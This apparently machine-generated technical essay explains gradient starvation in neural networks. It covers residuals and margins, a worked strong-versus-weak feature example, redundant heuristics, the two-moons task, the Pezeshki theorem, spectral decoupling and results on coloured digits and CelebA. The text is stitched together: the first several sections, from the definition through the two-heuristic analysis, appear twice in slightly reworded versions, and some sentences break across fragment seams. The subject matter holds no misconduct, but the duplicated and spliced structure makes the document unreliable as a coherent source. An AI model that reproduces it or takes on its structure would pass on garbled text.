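# Gradient starvation and why redundant heuristics persist in trained neural networks

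## Why a network that already fits its data stops changing

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network learns a useful pattern in its training data slowly, or not at all, because it already gets the same examples right using another pattern. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in proportion to the errors the network still makes. Once a few patterns are enough to get the training examples right, the errors shrink and so do the adjustments, so a pattern the network has barely learned by then may stay barely learned. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

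The same reasoning seems to apply to rules the network has already learned. Suppose a network has learned several rough heuristics that together fit the training data. With little error left, it is not obvious what would make training merge them or replace them with something simpler. This affects whether researchers should expect to find one compact algorithm or many overlapping heuristics inside a trained network. If training error were the only thing that changed the weights, heuristics that already worked would tend to persist, and a compact algorithm would need either to start forming early or to be favored by something other than training error.

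### From errors to weight changes

The easiest network to do the sums for has a single layer. Statisticians know it as logistic regression, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a full neural network as a series of such models stacked on top of each other. One of their examples is a film review, which the model has to label positive (1) or negative (0). The model works from features, meaning properties of the input that help predict the label: how many words like *great* the review contains, say, or how many like *awful*. (The word has drifted. Researchers who study the insides of networks also use it for single neurons, for directions in a network's internal activity and for parts of circuits, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. What matters for gradient starvation is the older sense, a property of the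 input that a network may or may not come to use.)

The model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. The sum, $z$, is called the logit and can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into the probability of the positive answer, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive logit gives a probability close to 1.

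The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a lower probability means a higher loss. Jurafsky and Martin's model gives one review a 0.70 chance of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. Gradient descent then computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

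For a positive example the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Its slope with respect to the logit is $p-1$, and the slope of the logit with respect to $w_j$ is just $x_j$. For a negative example the slope with respect to the logit is $p$. So for a label $y$ of either kind

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p-y)\,x_j .$$

The gap $y-p$ is called the residual. The gradient for each weight is minus the residual times the feature. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction, so each step adds the residual times the feature, scaled by a constant called the learning rate.

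Jurafsky and Martin work through one gradient descent step for a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The model begins at $p = 0.5$, so the residual is 0.5, and the step moves the weight to 0.15 for positive words, 0.10 for negative words and 0.05 for the constant term. The weight on negative words rises too because a single positive review contains no evidence against them. Extending their calculation, the new logit is 0.70, the probability is 0.67, and the residual is 0.33. The next step on this review will therefore be a third smaller for every weight, regardless of which feature contributed most to the prediction.

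That shared factor is the whole mechanism. An example has one residual, and it multiplies all of the example's features alike.

How fast the residual falls depends on the margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of its nearest rival. With two labels the rival's score stays at 0, so the margin is $z$ on a positive example and $-z$ on a negative one. The size of the residual at margin $m$ is

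$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which gives 0.5 at margin 0, 0.0067 at margin 5 and 0.000045 at margin 10. An example at margin 10 moves the weights about one eleven-thousandth as much as it did at the start.

Deeper networks learn many of their features themselves, which makes the gradient longer to write out, but the residual still appears in it. By the chain rule, as a plain-language account of *Gradient Starvation* by the same researchers explains, the change in any weight is the product of how strongly the output depends on that weight and how strongly the loss depends on the output. For cross-entropy, the second factor is the residual. Language models use the same loss over a whole vocabulary, with a logit for each possible next word, so the residual becomes a list of gaps, one per word.

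Depth does change how learning speeds up. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write out the equations for a network with one hidden layer, in which each layer learns at a speed equal to the residual times the current weight of the other layer. When both weights are small, both layers learn slowly. Learning speeds up as the weights grow, then slows again as the residual shrinks. A small residual is therefore enough to make learning slow, though learning can also be slow while the residual is large.

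"Stops" is also slightly too strong for cross-entropy, because the residual never reaches zero and the margin keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that under the hinge loss, an example contributes to the gradient at full strength until the output reaches a set target, here 1, and then contributes nothing. The gradual fading therefore depends on the loss function, and the sums below assume cross-entropy.

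### A strong feature next to a weak one

Take a single input with label 1 and two features, a strong one with value 1 and a weak one with value 0.1. Both weights start at zero. To avoid fussing over step sizes, let the weights change continuously, each at a rate equal to the residual times its feature (with a small learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time would be about a hundred steps). Then

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad z = w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 .$$

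The logit therefore grows at the rate $1.01/(1+e^z)$. The 1.01 is $1^2 + 0.1^2$, because each feature counts twice, once in moving its weight and once in turning the weight into score. Integrating from zero gives

$$z + e^{z} - 1 = 1.01\,t .$$

If the weak feature were the only one, the same calculation would give $z + e^z - 1 = 0.01\,t$. The table compares the two cases.

| Margin | Time | Residual | Weak feature's part of the logit | Weak feature's logit when trained alone for the same time |
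|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 151 | 0.0067 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

When the margin reaches 5, at time 151, the weak feature supplies about 0.05 of the logit. If it had been trained alone for the same time, it would have supplied about 0.63, nearly thirteen times as much.

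The strong feature slowed the weak one by using up the residual. Its share did not grow during training, because the feature values fix the ratio of the two contributions at 100 to 1 throughout. In the early rows, while the residual is still large, the weak feature learns almost as much alongside the strong one as it does alone. The columns separate later, when the strong feature has already fitted the example but the weak feature, alone, would still be learning at close to full speed.

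The weak feature could have brought the example to margin 5 on its own, at a time of about 15,200. More training does not close the gap. When the two features together reach margin 10, at a time of about 21,800, the weak feature contributes 0.1 to the logit, compared with 5.4 if it had been alone for all that time.

This does no harm on the training input, which the model gets right, but it does on an input where the strong feature is missing. At time 151, the model trained on both features gives such an input a probability of 0.51, barely better than chance, while the model trained on the weak feature alone would give 0.65.

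A feature can also be weak because it is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction $\lambda$ contains a second, although neither ever appears in the other class. Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for how strongly the hidden unit responds to the common and the rare feature, and $v$ for the unit's output weight. The response to the rare feature then grows at the rate

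$$\beta' = \frac{\lambda\, v}{1+e^{v(\alpha+\beta)}} .$$

The $\alpha$ in the denominator causes the starvation. As the network learns the common feature, $\alpha$ rises and the rare feature's update shrinks exponentially. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the paper's bound implies that a network that is 99.99% confident on inputs with the common feature is at most 72% confident on an input that contains only the rare one.

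Pezeshki and colleagues later defined gradient starvation by the end state of training, in which strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's response to another, and proved that it occurs under stated conditions. Their informal explanation is the one given above, that examples stop contributing gradient once one feature handles them. That explanation is about what happens during training, which the definition does not cover, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the 2020 paper does not explicitly show the gradients diminishing over the course of training. The residual column in the two-feature example shows this decline directly, but that model has only two weights.

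### When two heuristics both work

Suppose a network has already learned more than one way of getting the answer. A heuristic is a simple rule inside a network that gives the right answer on some inputs but not all. A circuit is a set of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it similarly, as the part of a network that implements a specific function. Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this field.

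Let two heuristics A and B both feed the logit, with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$z = a\,A(x) + b\,B(x) .$$

Would gradient descent prefer to rely on one of them? Move a little weight from B to A, so that $a$ rises by some small amount and $b$ falls by the same amount. On each example the logit then changes in proportion to $A(x) - B(x)$. Multiply by the residual, add up over the training examples, and the pressure to shift weight from B to A is

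$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\bigl(A(x_i) - B(x_i)\bigr) .$$

There are two quite separate ways for this sum to vanish.

If A and B are exactly redundant, meaning they give the same output on every training example, each bracket on the right is zero, and so is the sum, whatever the loss. Even if the network gets half its examples wrong and the residuals are large, training doesn't favor either A or B. Each update changes both weights by the same amount, so any difference between their random starting values remains. If $a$ starts at 2 and $b$ at 0.5, they stay 1.5 apart throughout training.

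A and B are partially redundant when they overlap but fail on different examples, so that keeping both lowers the loss. The brackets are then not all zero, and individual terms can be large early in training, but they shrink because the residuals shrink. Suppose every label is 1, A outputs 1 on all the examples, and B does the same except on one, where it outputs 0. This is the extreme case for dropping B, since A is better and B adds nothing that A lacks. Only the example B gets wrong contributes to the sum, and its margin is just $a$. The pressure towards A is 0.5 when both weights are zero, 0.0067 when both have grown to 5, and 0.000045 when both reach 10. Even then, B's weight is still growing a little because of the examples B gets right.

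If A and B each cover some of the other's failures, the terms in the sum have both signs, and training may settle on a mixture of the two heuristics in which the terms cancel. The sum is then also zero, but I would not call this an absence of pressure. Training keeps both heuristics in place, because moving away from the mixture in either direction raises the loss.

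## Why a network that already fits its data stops changing

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network learns a useful pattern in its training data slowly or not at all because it already gets the same examples right using another pattern. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) in proportion to the errors it still makes. Once a few patterns suffice to get the training examples right, the errors shrink and so do the adjustments, so a pattern the network has barely learned by then may stay that way. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of it in *Gradient Starvation*.

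The same reasoning seems to apply to patterns the network has already learned. If several rough heuristics together fit the training data, little error remains, and it is not obvious what would make training merge them or replace them with something simpler. This affects whether researchers should expect to find one compact algorithm or many overlapping heuristics inside a trained network. If training error were the only thing that changed the weights, a network whose heuristics already worked would tend to keep them, and a compact algorithm would need to start forming early or be favored by something else.

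### From errors to weight changes

The easiest network to do the sums for has a single layer. Statisticians know it as logistic regression, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a full neural network as a series of such models stacked on top of each other. One of their examples is a film review, which the model has to label positive (1) or negative (0). The model works from features, meaning properties of the input that help predict the label: how many words like *great* the review contains, say, or how many like *awful*. (The word has drifted. Researchers who study the insides of networks also use it for single neurons, for directions in a network's internal activity and for parts of circuits, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. What matters for gradient starvation is the older sense, a property of the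 input that a network may or may not come to use.)

The model multiplies each feature $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. The total, $z$, is called the logit and can be any real number. The sigmoid function converts it into the probability of the positive answer, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive logit becomes a probability close to 1.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a lower probability means a higher loss. Jurafsky and Martin's model gives one review a 0.70 chance of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. Gradient descent then calculates how steeply the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

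For a positive example the loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Its slope with respect to the logit is $p-1$, and the slope of the logit with respect to $w_j$ is just $x_j$. For a negative example the slope with respect to the logit is $p$. So for a label $y$ of either kind

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p-y)\,x_j .$$

The gap $y-p$ is the residual. The gradient for each weight is the negative of the residual times the weight's feature. Gradient descent moves each weight in the opposite direction to its gradient, and a constant called the learning rate scales the size of the step.

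Jurafsky and Martin work through one training step on a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones. All weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The model begins at $p = 0.5$, so the residual is 0.5, and the step moves the weight for positive words to 0.15, the weight for negative words to 0.10, and the constant term to 0.05. The weight for negative words rises too because a single positive review contains no evidence against them. If we extend their calculation, the new logit is 0.70, the probability is 0.67, and the residual has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33. The next step on this review will therefore be a third smaller for every weight, regardless of which feature contributed most to the prediction.

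That shared factor is the whole mechanism. An example has one residual, and it multiplies all of the example's features alike.

How fast the residual falls depends on the margin, which is how far the score of the correct answer exceeds that of its nearest rival. With two labels the rival's score stays at 0, so the margin is $z$ on a positive example and $-z$ on a negative one. The size of the residual at margin $m$ is

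$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which gives 0.5 at margin 0, 0.0067 at margin 5 and 0.000045 at margin 10. An example at margin 10 moves the weights about one eleven-thousandth as much as it did at the start.

Deeper networks build many of their features themselves, which makes the gradient calculation longer, but the gradient still contains the residual. A plain-language account of *Gradient Starvation* by the same researchers explains that, by the chain rule, the change in any weight is the product of how strongly the output depends on that weight and how strongly the loss depends on the output. For cross-entropy, the second factor is the residual. Language models use the same loss over a whole vocabulary. Each possible next word has its own logit, so the residual becomes a list of gaps, one per word.

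Depth does change how learning starts. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write out the equations for a network with one hidden layer, in which the speed of each layer depends on the residual and on the current weight of the other layer. When both weights are small, both change slowly. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up, and then slows again as the residual shrinks. A small residual is enough to make learning slow, but learning can also be slow when the residual is large.

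Under cross-entropy, the network doesn't quite stop changing, because the residual never reaches zero. The margin keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that under the hinge loss, an example contributes to the gradient at full strength until the output reaches a set target, and then contributes nothing. The gradual fading therefore depends on the loss function, and the calculations below assume cross-entropy.

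### A strong feature next to a weak one

Take a single input with label 1 and two features, a strong one with value 1 and a weak one with value 0.1. Both weights start at zero. To avoid fussing over step sizes, let the weights change continuously, each at a rate equal to the residual times its feature (at a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time would be about a hundred steps). Then

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{0.1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad z = w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 .$$

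The logit therefore grows at the rate $1.01/(1+e^z)$. The 1.01 is $1^2 + 0.1^2$, because each feature counts twice, once in moving its weight and once in turning the weight into score. Integrating from zero gives

$$z + e^{z} - 1 = 1.01\,t .$$

If the weak feature were the only one, the same calculation would give $z + e^z - 1 = 0.01\,t$. The table compares the two cases.

| Margin | Time | Residual | Weak feature's part of the logit | Weak feature's logit when trained alone for the same time |
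|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 151 | 0.0067 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The margin reaches 5 at time 151. By then, the weak feature supplies about 0.05 of the logit. If it had been trained alone for the same time, it would have supplied about 0.63, nearly thirteen times as much.

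The strong feature limited the weak one by using up the residual. Its share of the total stayed constant throughout training, because the feature values fix the ratio of the two contributions at 100 to 1. At margin 1, the residual is still large, and the weak feature has learned nearly as much as it would have alone. The columns separate later, when the strong feature has already fitted the example but the weak feature, alone, would still have been learning at close to full speed.

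On its own, the weak feature would have brought the example to margin 5 at a time of about 15,200. More training does not close the gap. When the pair reaches margin 10, at a time of about 21,800, the weak feature contributes 0.1 to the logit, whereas alone it would have contributed 5.4 by then.

This does no harm on the training input, which the model gets right, but it makes the model worse on an input where the strong feature is missing. At time 151, the model with both features gives such an input a probability of 0.51, barely above chance, while a model trained on the weak feature alone would give it 0.65.

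A feature can also lose out because it is rare. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction $\lambda$ contains another, although neither ever appears in the opposite class. Write $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for how strongly the hidden unit responds to the common and the rare feature, and $v$ for the unit's output weight. The response to the rare feature then grows at the rate

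$$\beta' = \frac{\lambda\, v}{1+e^{v(\alpha+\beta)}} .$$

The $\alpha$ in the denominator causes the starvation. As the network learns the common feature, $\alpha$ rises and the rare feature's update shrinks sharply. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound implies that a network 99.99% confident on inputs with the common feature is at most 72% confident on an input that contains only the rare one.

Pezeshki and colleagues later defined the effect by the end state of training, where strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's response to another, and proved that it occurs under stated conditions. Their informal explanation is that examples stop contributing gradient during training once one feature handles them, which is not quite the same claim. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that the 2020 paper does not explicitly show the gradients diminishing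 during training. The residual column in the two-feature example shows this decline directly, but that model has only two weights.

### When two heuristics both work

Suppose a network has already learned more than one way to get the answer. A heuristic is a simple rule inside a network that gives the right answer on some inputs but not all. A circuit is a set of weights and units that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly defines it as a part of the network that implements a specific function. Finding circuits is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

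Let two heuristics A and B both feed the logit, with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$z = a\,A(x) + b\,B(x) .$$

Would gradient descent come to rely on one of them? Move a little weight from B to A, so that $a$ rises by some small amount and $b$ falls by the same amount. On each example the logit then changes in proportion to $A(x) - B(x)$. Multiply by the residual, add up over the training examples, and the pressure to shift weight from B to A is

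$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,\bigl(A(x_i) - B(x_i)\bigr) .$$

This pressure can be missing for two reasons, and they are worth keeping apart.

If A and B are exactly redundant, meaning they give the same output on every training example, every difference $A(x_i) - B(x_i)$ is zero, so the sum is zero at any loss. Even if the network gets half its examples wrong, with large residuals everywhere, training does not favor A or B. The errors change both weights by the same amount, so the gap between their random starting values does not change during training. If $a$ starts at 2 and $b$ at 0.5, they stay 1.5 apart.

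A and B are partially redundant when they overlap but fail on different examples, so that keeping both lowers the loss. Some of the differences are then nonzero, and their terms can be large early in training, but they shrink as the residuals shrink. The numbers are simplest in a lopsided case where A is strictly better. Suppose every label is 1, A outputs 1 on every example, and B does the same except on one, where it outputs 0. Only that example contributes to the sum, and its margin is $a$. The pressure towards A is 0.5 when both weights are zero, 0.0067 when both have reached 5, and 0.000045 when both have reached 10. Even then, B's weight is still growing slightly because of the examples B gets right.

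If A and B each cover some of the other's failures, the terms have both signs, and training may settle on a mixture of A and B where the terms cancel. The sum is also zero in this case, but the pressure is not missing. Training actively holds both heuristics in place, because moving away from the mixture in either direction raises the loss.

What could make the network change again depends on whether the redundancy is exact or partial. If A and B are exactly redundant, larger errors on the same examples do not separate them. That requires either a new example on which they disagree or an influence on the weights that does not come from the errors. If A and B are partially redundant, the data already contains examples that separate them, and anything that kept the residuals on those examples from shrinking would restore the gradient that separates A from B.

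Replacement by a better algorithm C, which the network has only begun to build, looks even harder. The gradient on C's weight is the sum of each residual times C's output, so it is small when the residuals are small. If C's internal weights are also small, the one-hidden-layer equations imply that C would grow slowly even with large residuals. This analysis assumes that A and B have fixed outputs, but in a real network they share weights with each other and with the rest of the network, and their internal computations can change.

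### Three claims that can come apart

The statement "networks stop learning once they fit the data" combines three claims, and evidence for one is rather weak evidence for the others.

In gradient starvation proper, useful features go unlearned because an easier feature already fits the data. The plain-language account illustrates this with a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. A network could reach zero training loss by learning either to play chess or to read the arrows. Once it has learned to read the arrows, the information about how to play is still in the data but produces no error to learn from. To demonstrate this in practice, an experimenter needs a feature that a network does learn when the easy one is absent. Such competition between features is now textbook background, and *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026)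 cites several studies of it to explain why a network can fit its training data without learning the underlying relation.

Gradient starvation alone does not explain why working heuristics neither merge nor get replaced, because the network has already learned them. In fact, gradient descent can do some merging unaided. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each symbol to the next, to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones was odd. The task needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Trained on every string up to length 10, the network first built a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising them. States then began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero, and the network abruptly became accurate on much longer strings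 as well.

Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation of why states merge needs no weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights, applied throughout training) and no noise. If two strings require the same answers and the network already gets one of them right, moving the other string's state towards that one's state reduces the error. Merging is therefore a by-product of fixing mistakes, which fits the residual argument rather well. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every possible continuation. But many pairs that also agreed on every continuation never merged, and the trained network had far more than two states. They say redundant states are to be expected because the network can answer correctly on strings of any length without merging all of them, and some pairs may never come close enough during training to interact.

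This claim is hard to check in larger networks because finding one circuit that explains a behaviour does not rule out another that does the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the circuits researchers find for a behaviour need not be unique.

Some forces do consolidate heuristics, either by merging several into one or by replacing several with one. Weight decay is the obvious candidate because it acts on the weights even when the residuals are nearly zero, but it does not always consolidate. Suppose two heuristics are exact copies whose weights must add up to 5. The squared penalty is 25 if one copy has all the weight and 12.5 if the weight is split equally, so in this simplest case weight decay favors keeping both.

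In a real network, the outcome seems to depend on details of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a neuron drops out of use when its share of the gradient is small compared with the rest of its update, such as weight decay. In a language model of 30 million parameters, trained with the common optimiser Adam and a squared-weight penalty added to the loss, 24% of the units in one type of layer ended up nearly unused. Balancing the decay unit by unit cut that to 1.3% and lowered the loss on held-out text. AdamW, which applies the decay separately from the gradient, left 0.9% nearly unused. These results are empirical, and the paper checks only for modular addition that the learned algorithm stays the same. Still, they suggest that the size of a circuit does not depend on the task alone.

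## Two moons, coloured digits and the theory of gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues derived their bound by comparing how fast the network's responses to a rare and a common feature grow. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the class contains the rare feature, the response to the common feature grows at least $1/\lambda$ times as fast as the response to the rare one, so the rare feature's logit is at most $\lambda$ times the common feature's. The table gives the resulting upper limit on the network's confidence about an input that contains only the rare feature.

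| Share of the class with the rare feature | Ceiling when the network is 99% confident about the common feature | Ceiling at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

Rarity alone would reduce the network's confidence about the rare feature much less. Suppose a tenth of the examples contained the rare feature without the common one, and the output weight were fixed at 1 for simplicity. The rare feature's logit would then grow like that of any feature trained alone, but ten times more slowly. By the time the network was 99.99% confident about the common feature, it would be about 99.9% confident about the rare one. So the ceiling of 72% comes almost entirely from the rare feature appearing in examples that the network can already classify using the common feature.

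The proof relies on the strong assumptions that a flat boundary can divide the two classes and that each hidden unit responds to only one class from the start. For a more realistic test, Tachet des Combes and colleagues took photographs of cats and dogs, made the dogs brighter and the cats darker, and trained a standard deep network on them. It classified every altered test image correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones, slightly worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed the animals' whiskers and shapes, and networks can learn from these features, since a small image network in *Gradient Starvation* reached 95.2% accuracy on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs from another collection.

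They conclude that the most frequent feature starved all the others. But brightness is also much simpler than a whisker, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether the network never learned about whiskers or learned about them and gave them too little weight to matter.

### Two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues shifted the focus from frequent features to strong ones. Their first example is the two-moons task, in which a network must separate two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on two arrangements of the points. In the first, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. In the second, a slight shift opened a gap of 0.1 between the crescents, and the boundary became almost straight.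 The network used horizontal position and largely ignored vertical position. The boundary passed very close to some of the points, although the training loss was nearly zero.

The first arrangement is the control that the cat and dog experiment lacks. It shows that the network can learn to use the vertical axis and does so when the horizontal axis alone is not enough to separate the classes.

Pezeshki and colleagues tried the usual remedies on the second arrangement: longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), batch normalization (rescaling the activity inside the network), the Adam optimiser, and a change of architecture or coordinates. None produced a curved boundary. Most of these runs used 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so they don't rule out an effect of much larger learning rates. The failure of weight decay matters more here because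 it shows that, at least on this task, a force that keeps acting after the residuals have shrunk was not enough to make the network learn the second feature.

### The theorem

To explain the result, Pezeshki and colleagues replace the network with a simpler one. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. If $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\hat y$ the list of logits on the training examples, then

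$$\hat y = \Phi\,\theta .$$

Each row of the matrix $\Phi$ belongs to one training example and records how much the logit on that example changes when each weight changes. Let $Y$ be the matrix that flips the sign of the rows with negative labels, so that a positive number always means a push towards the correct answer. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into independent patterns, then gives

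$$Y\Phi = U S V^{T} .$$

A "feature" in this theory is one of these patterns. Feature $j$ has a direction in the space of weights (a row of $V^T$), a strength $s_j$ (an entry of $S$), and a column of $U$ that gives how much of the feature each example contains. The network's response to the features is $z = U^{T}Y\hat y = SV^{T}\theta$.

Two properties of the input that always occur together in the same proportion count as a single pattern in the theorem, however different they look to a person. The single input with a strong and a weak feature, used earlier to show the residual shrinking, has only one pattern, so the theorem cannot describe the competition between those two features.

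The loss is cross-entropy plus weight decay, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the decay. At the minimum, the pull of the decay on each weight exactly balances the push from the errors. Write $r_i$ for the size of the residual on example $i$. The balance then gives

$$z_j^{*} = \frac{s_j^{2}}{\lambda}\sum_i U_{ij}\, r_i ,$$

so the response to a feature depends on its own strength and on the residuals of the examples that contain it. Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if $z_2^*$ falls when $s_1^2$ rises, and they prove that this happens in a case with two examples and two features. Feature 1 belongs mainly to the first example but reaches a little way into the second, which is mainly the territory of feature 2. Strengthening feature 1 raises the margin on the second example, lowers its residual, and so takes away part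 of what sustained the response to feature 2. The change in the first example's residual works in the opposite direction, but the total is negative as long as feature 1 is the stronger of the two.

The theorem gives the sign of the effect but not its size. The size is easy to calculate for a toy case they use, in which the overlap between the features is larger and feature 2 has strength 2. If the weight decay coefficient is 1, the response to feature 2 falls from 0.21 to 0.19 to 0.16 as the strength of feature 1 rises from 2 to 4 to 6. Tripling the strength of feature 1 therefore reduces the response to feature 2 by about a quarter. This meets the definition of starvation, but feature 2 is still learned.

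The definition concerns the end state of training, so the theorem compares the end points of different training problems. The loss includes weight decay, which gives each problem a finite optimum where the weak feature's response stays low however long training lasts. Without weight decay, separable data has no finite optimum, because the margins can always grow. Pezeshki and colleagues derive their result by following one variable per example instead of the weights, and they point out that the two methods must reach the same end point but may take different paths to it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that strong features depress weak ones in the final network, but it does not establish that fading gradients are the cause.

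### A penalty on confidence

The remedy they propose is spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\hat y\|^{2} ,$$

with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. In terms of the patterns, the new penalty brakes each direction in proportion to its squared strength, which cancels the advantage of the strong ones. In terms of the examples, the margin $m_i$ on each one now settles where

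$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}} = \lambda\, m_i .$$

This equation is decoupled because it includes neither the other examples nor the strength of any feature. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a single logit settles near 3.4, where the residual is about 0.034, whereas under plain cross-entropy the residual would keep falling.

Pezeshki and colleagues give an intuition for why the penalty helps. A network can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already has or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option because the added confidence also inflates the logits on examples the network has already fitted.

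The penalty exactly cancels the residual of 0.034, so the residual creates no lasting push towards new features. The penalty changes the training target. Plain cross-entropy rewards any increase in any margin, whereas spectral decoupling favours about the same margin on every example. In the two-moons task, a straight boundary gives large margins to distant points and small ones to points beside the gap. Evening out these margins requires a curved boundary, which Pezeshki and colleagues obtained with spectral decoupling. They conjecture that squared-error loss suffers less from starvation because it also sets a fixed target for each example.

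By the same logic, the penalty should not help a weak feature that always appears in a fixed proportion to a strong one. In the earlier example with feature values 1 and 0.1, the weights would still grow in the ratio 10 to 1, and the weak feature would contribute only about 0.03 to a final logit of 3.4. Evening out the margins helps only when the strong feature gives some examples larger margins than others.

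### Digits, faces and perturbed images

In the best-known test, a network must tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, each coloured red or green. In training, the colour agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one half of the data and 90% in the other. At test time it agrees on only 10%. The experimenters deliberately mislabel a quarter of the images, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%.

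| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Plain cross-entropy on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization searches for features that predict equally well in several separate training sets, so each image must be labelled with the set it came from. Spectral decoupling can be used without these set labels, which is part of its appeal.

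Pezeshki and colleagues then tested the trained networks on images with the digit removed, leaving only the colour. The plain network and the one with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to rely on colour. But the plain network's predictions were completely confident, while the other's were not. When the digit was restored, shape outweighed colour in the less confident network, which scored 67.2%, while the plain one scored 23.9%. The plain-language account of *Gradient Starvation* explains that the method makes the network learn shape as well as colour, rather than ignore colour.

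This is not a pure case of a redundant feature going unlearned, because colour predicts the noisy training labels better than shape does, so there is good reason for a network to rely on it. The plain network's 91.1% accuracy on the training data is also higher than colour alone could give, so it had learned something else as well, perhaps a little of the shape or the quirks of individual images. It was trained without weight decay, so the theorem about the optimum with weight decay does not strictly apply to it.

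A second test used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and the task was to classify hair as blond or dark. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images. Plain training classified 94.61% of all test images correctly, but only 40.35% of those showing blond men, the group with the lowest accuracy. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy to 83.24% and lowered average accuracy to 91.64%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group and requires the groups to be specified in advance, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.78%.

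For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used a modified penalty that pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero. They set this value and the penalty's strength separately for each hair colour because the two classes are very unequal in size. Some of the gain may therefore come from rebalancing the classes and not from the network learning a new feature.

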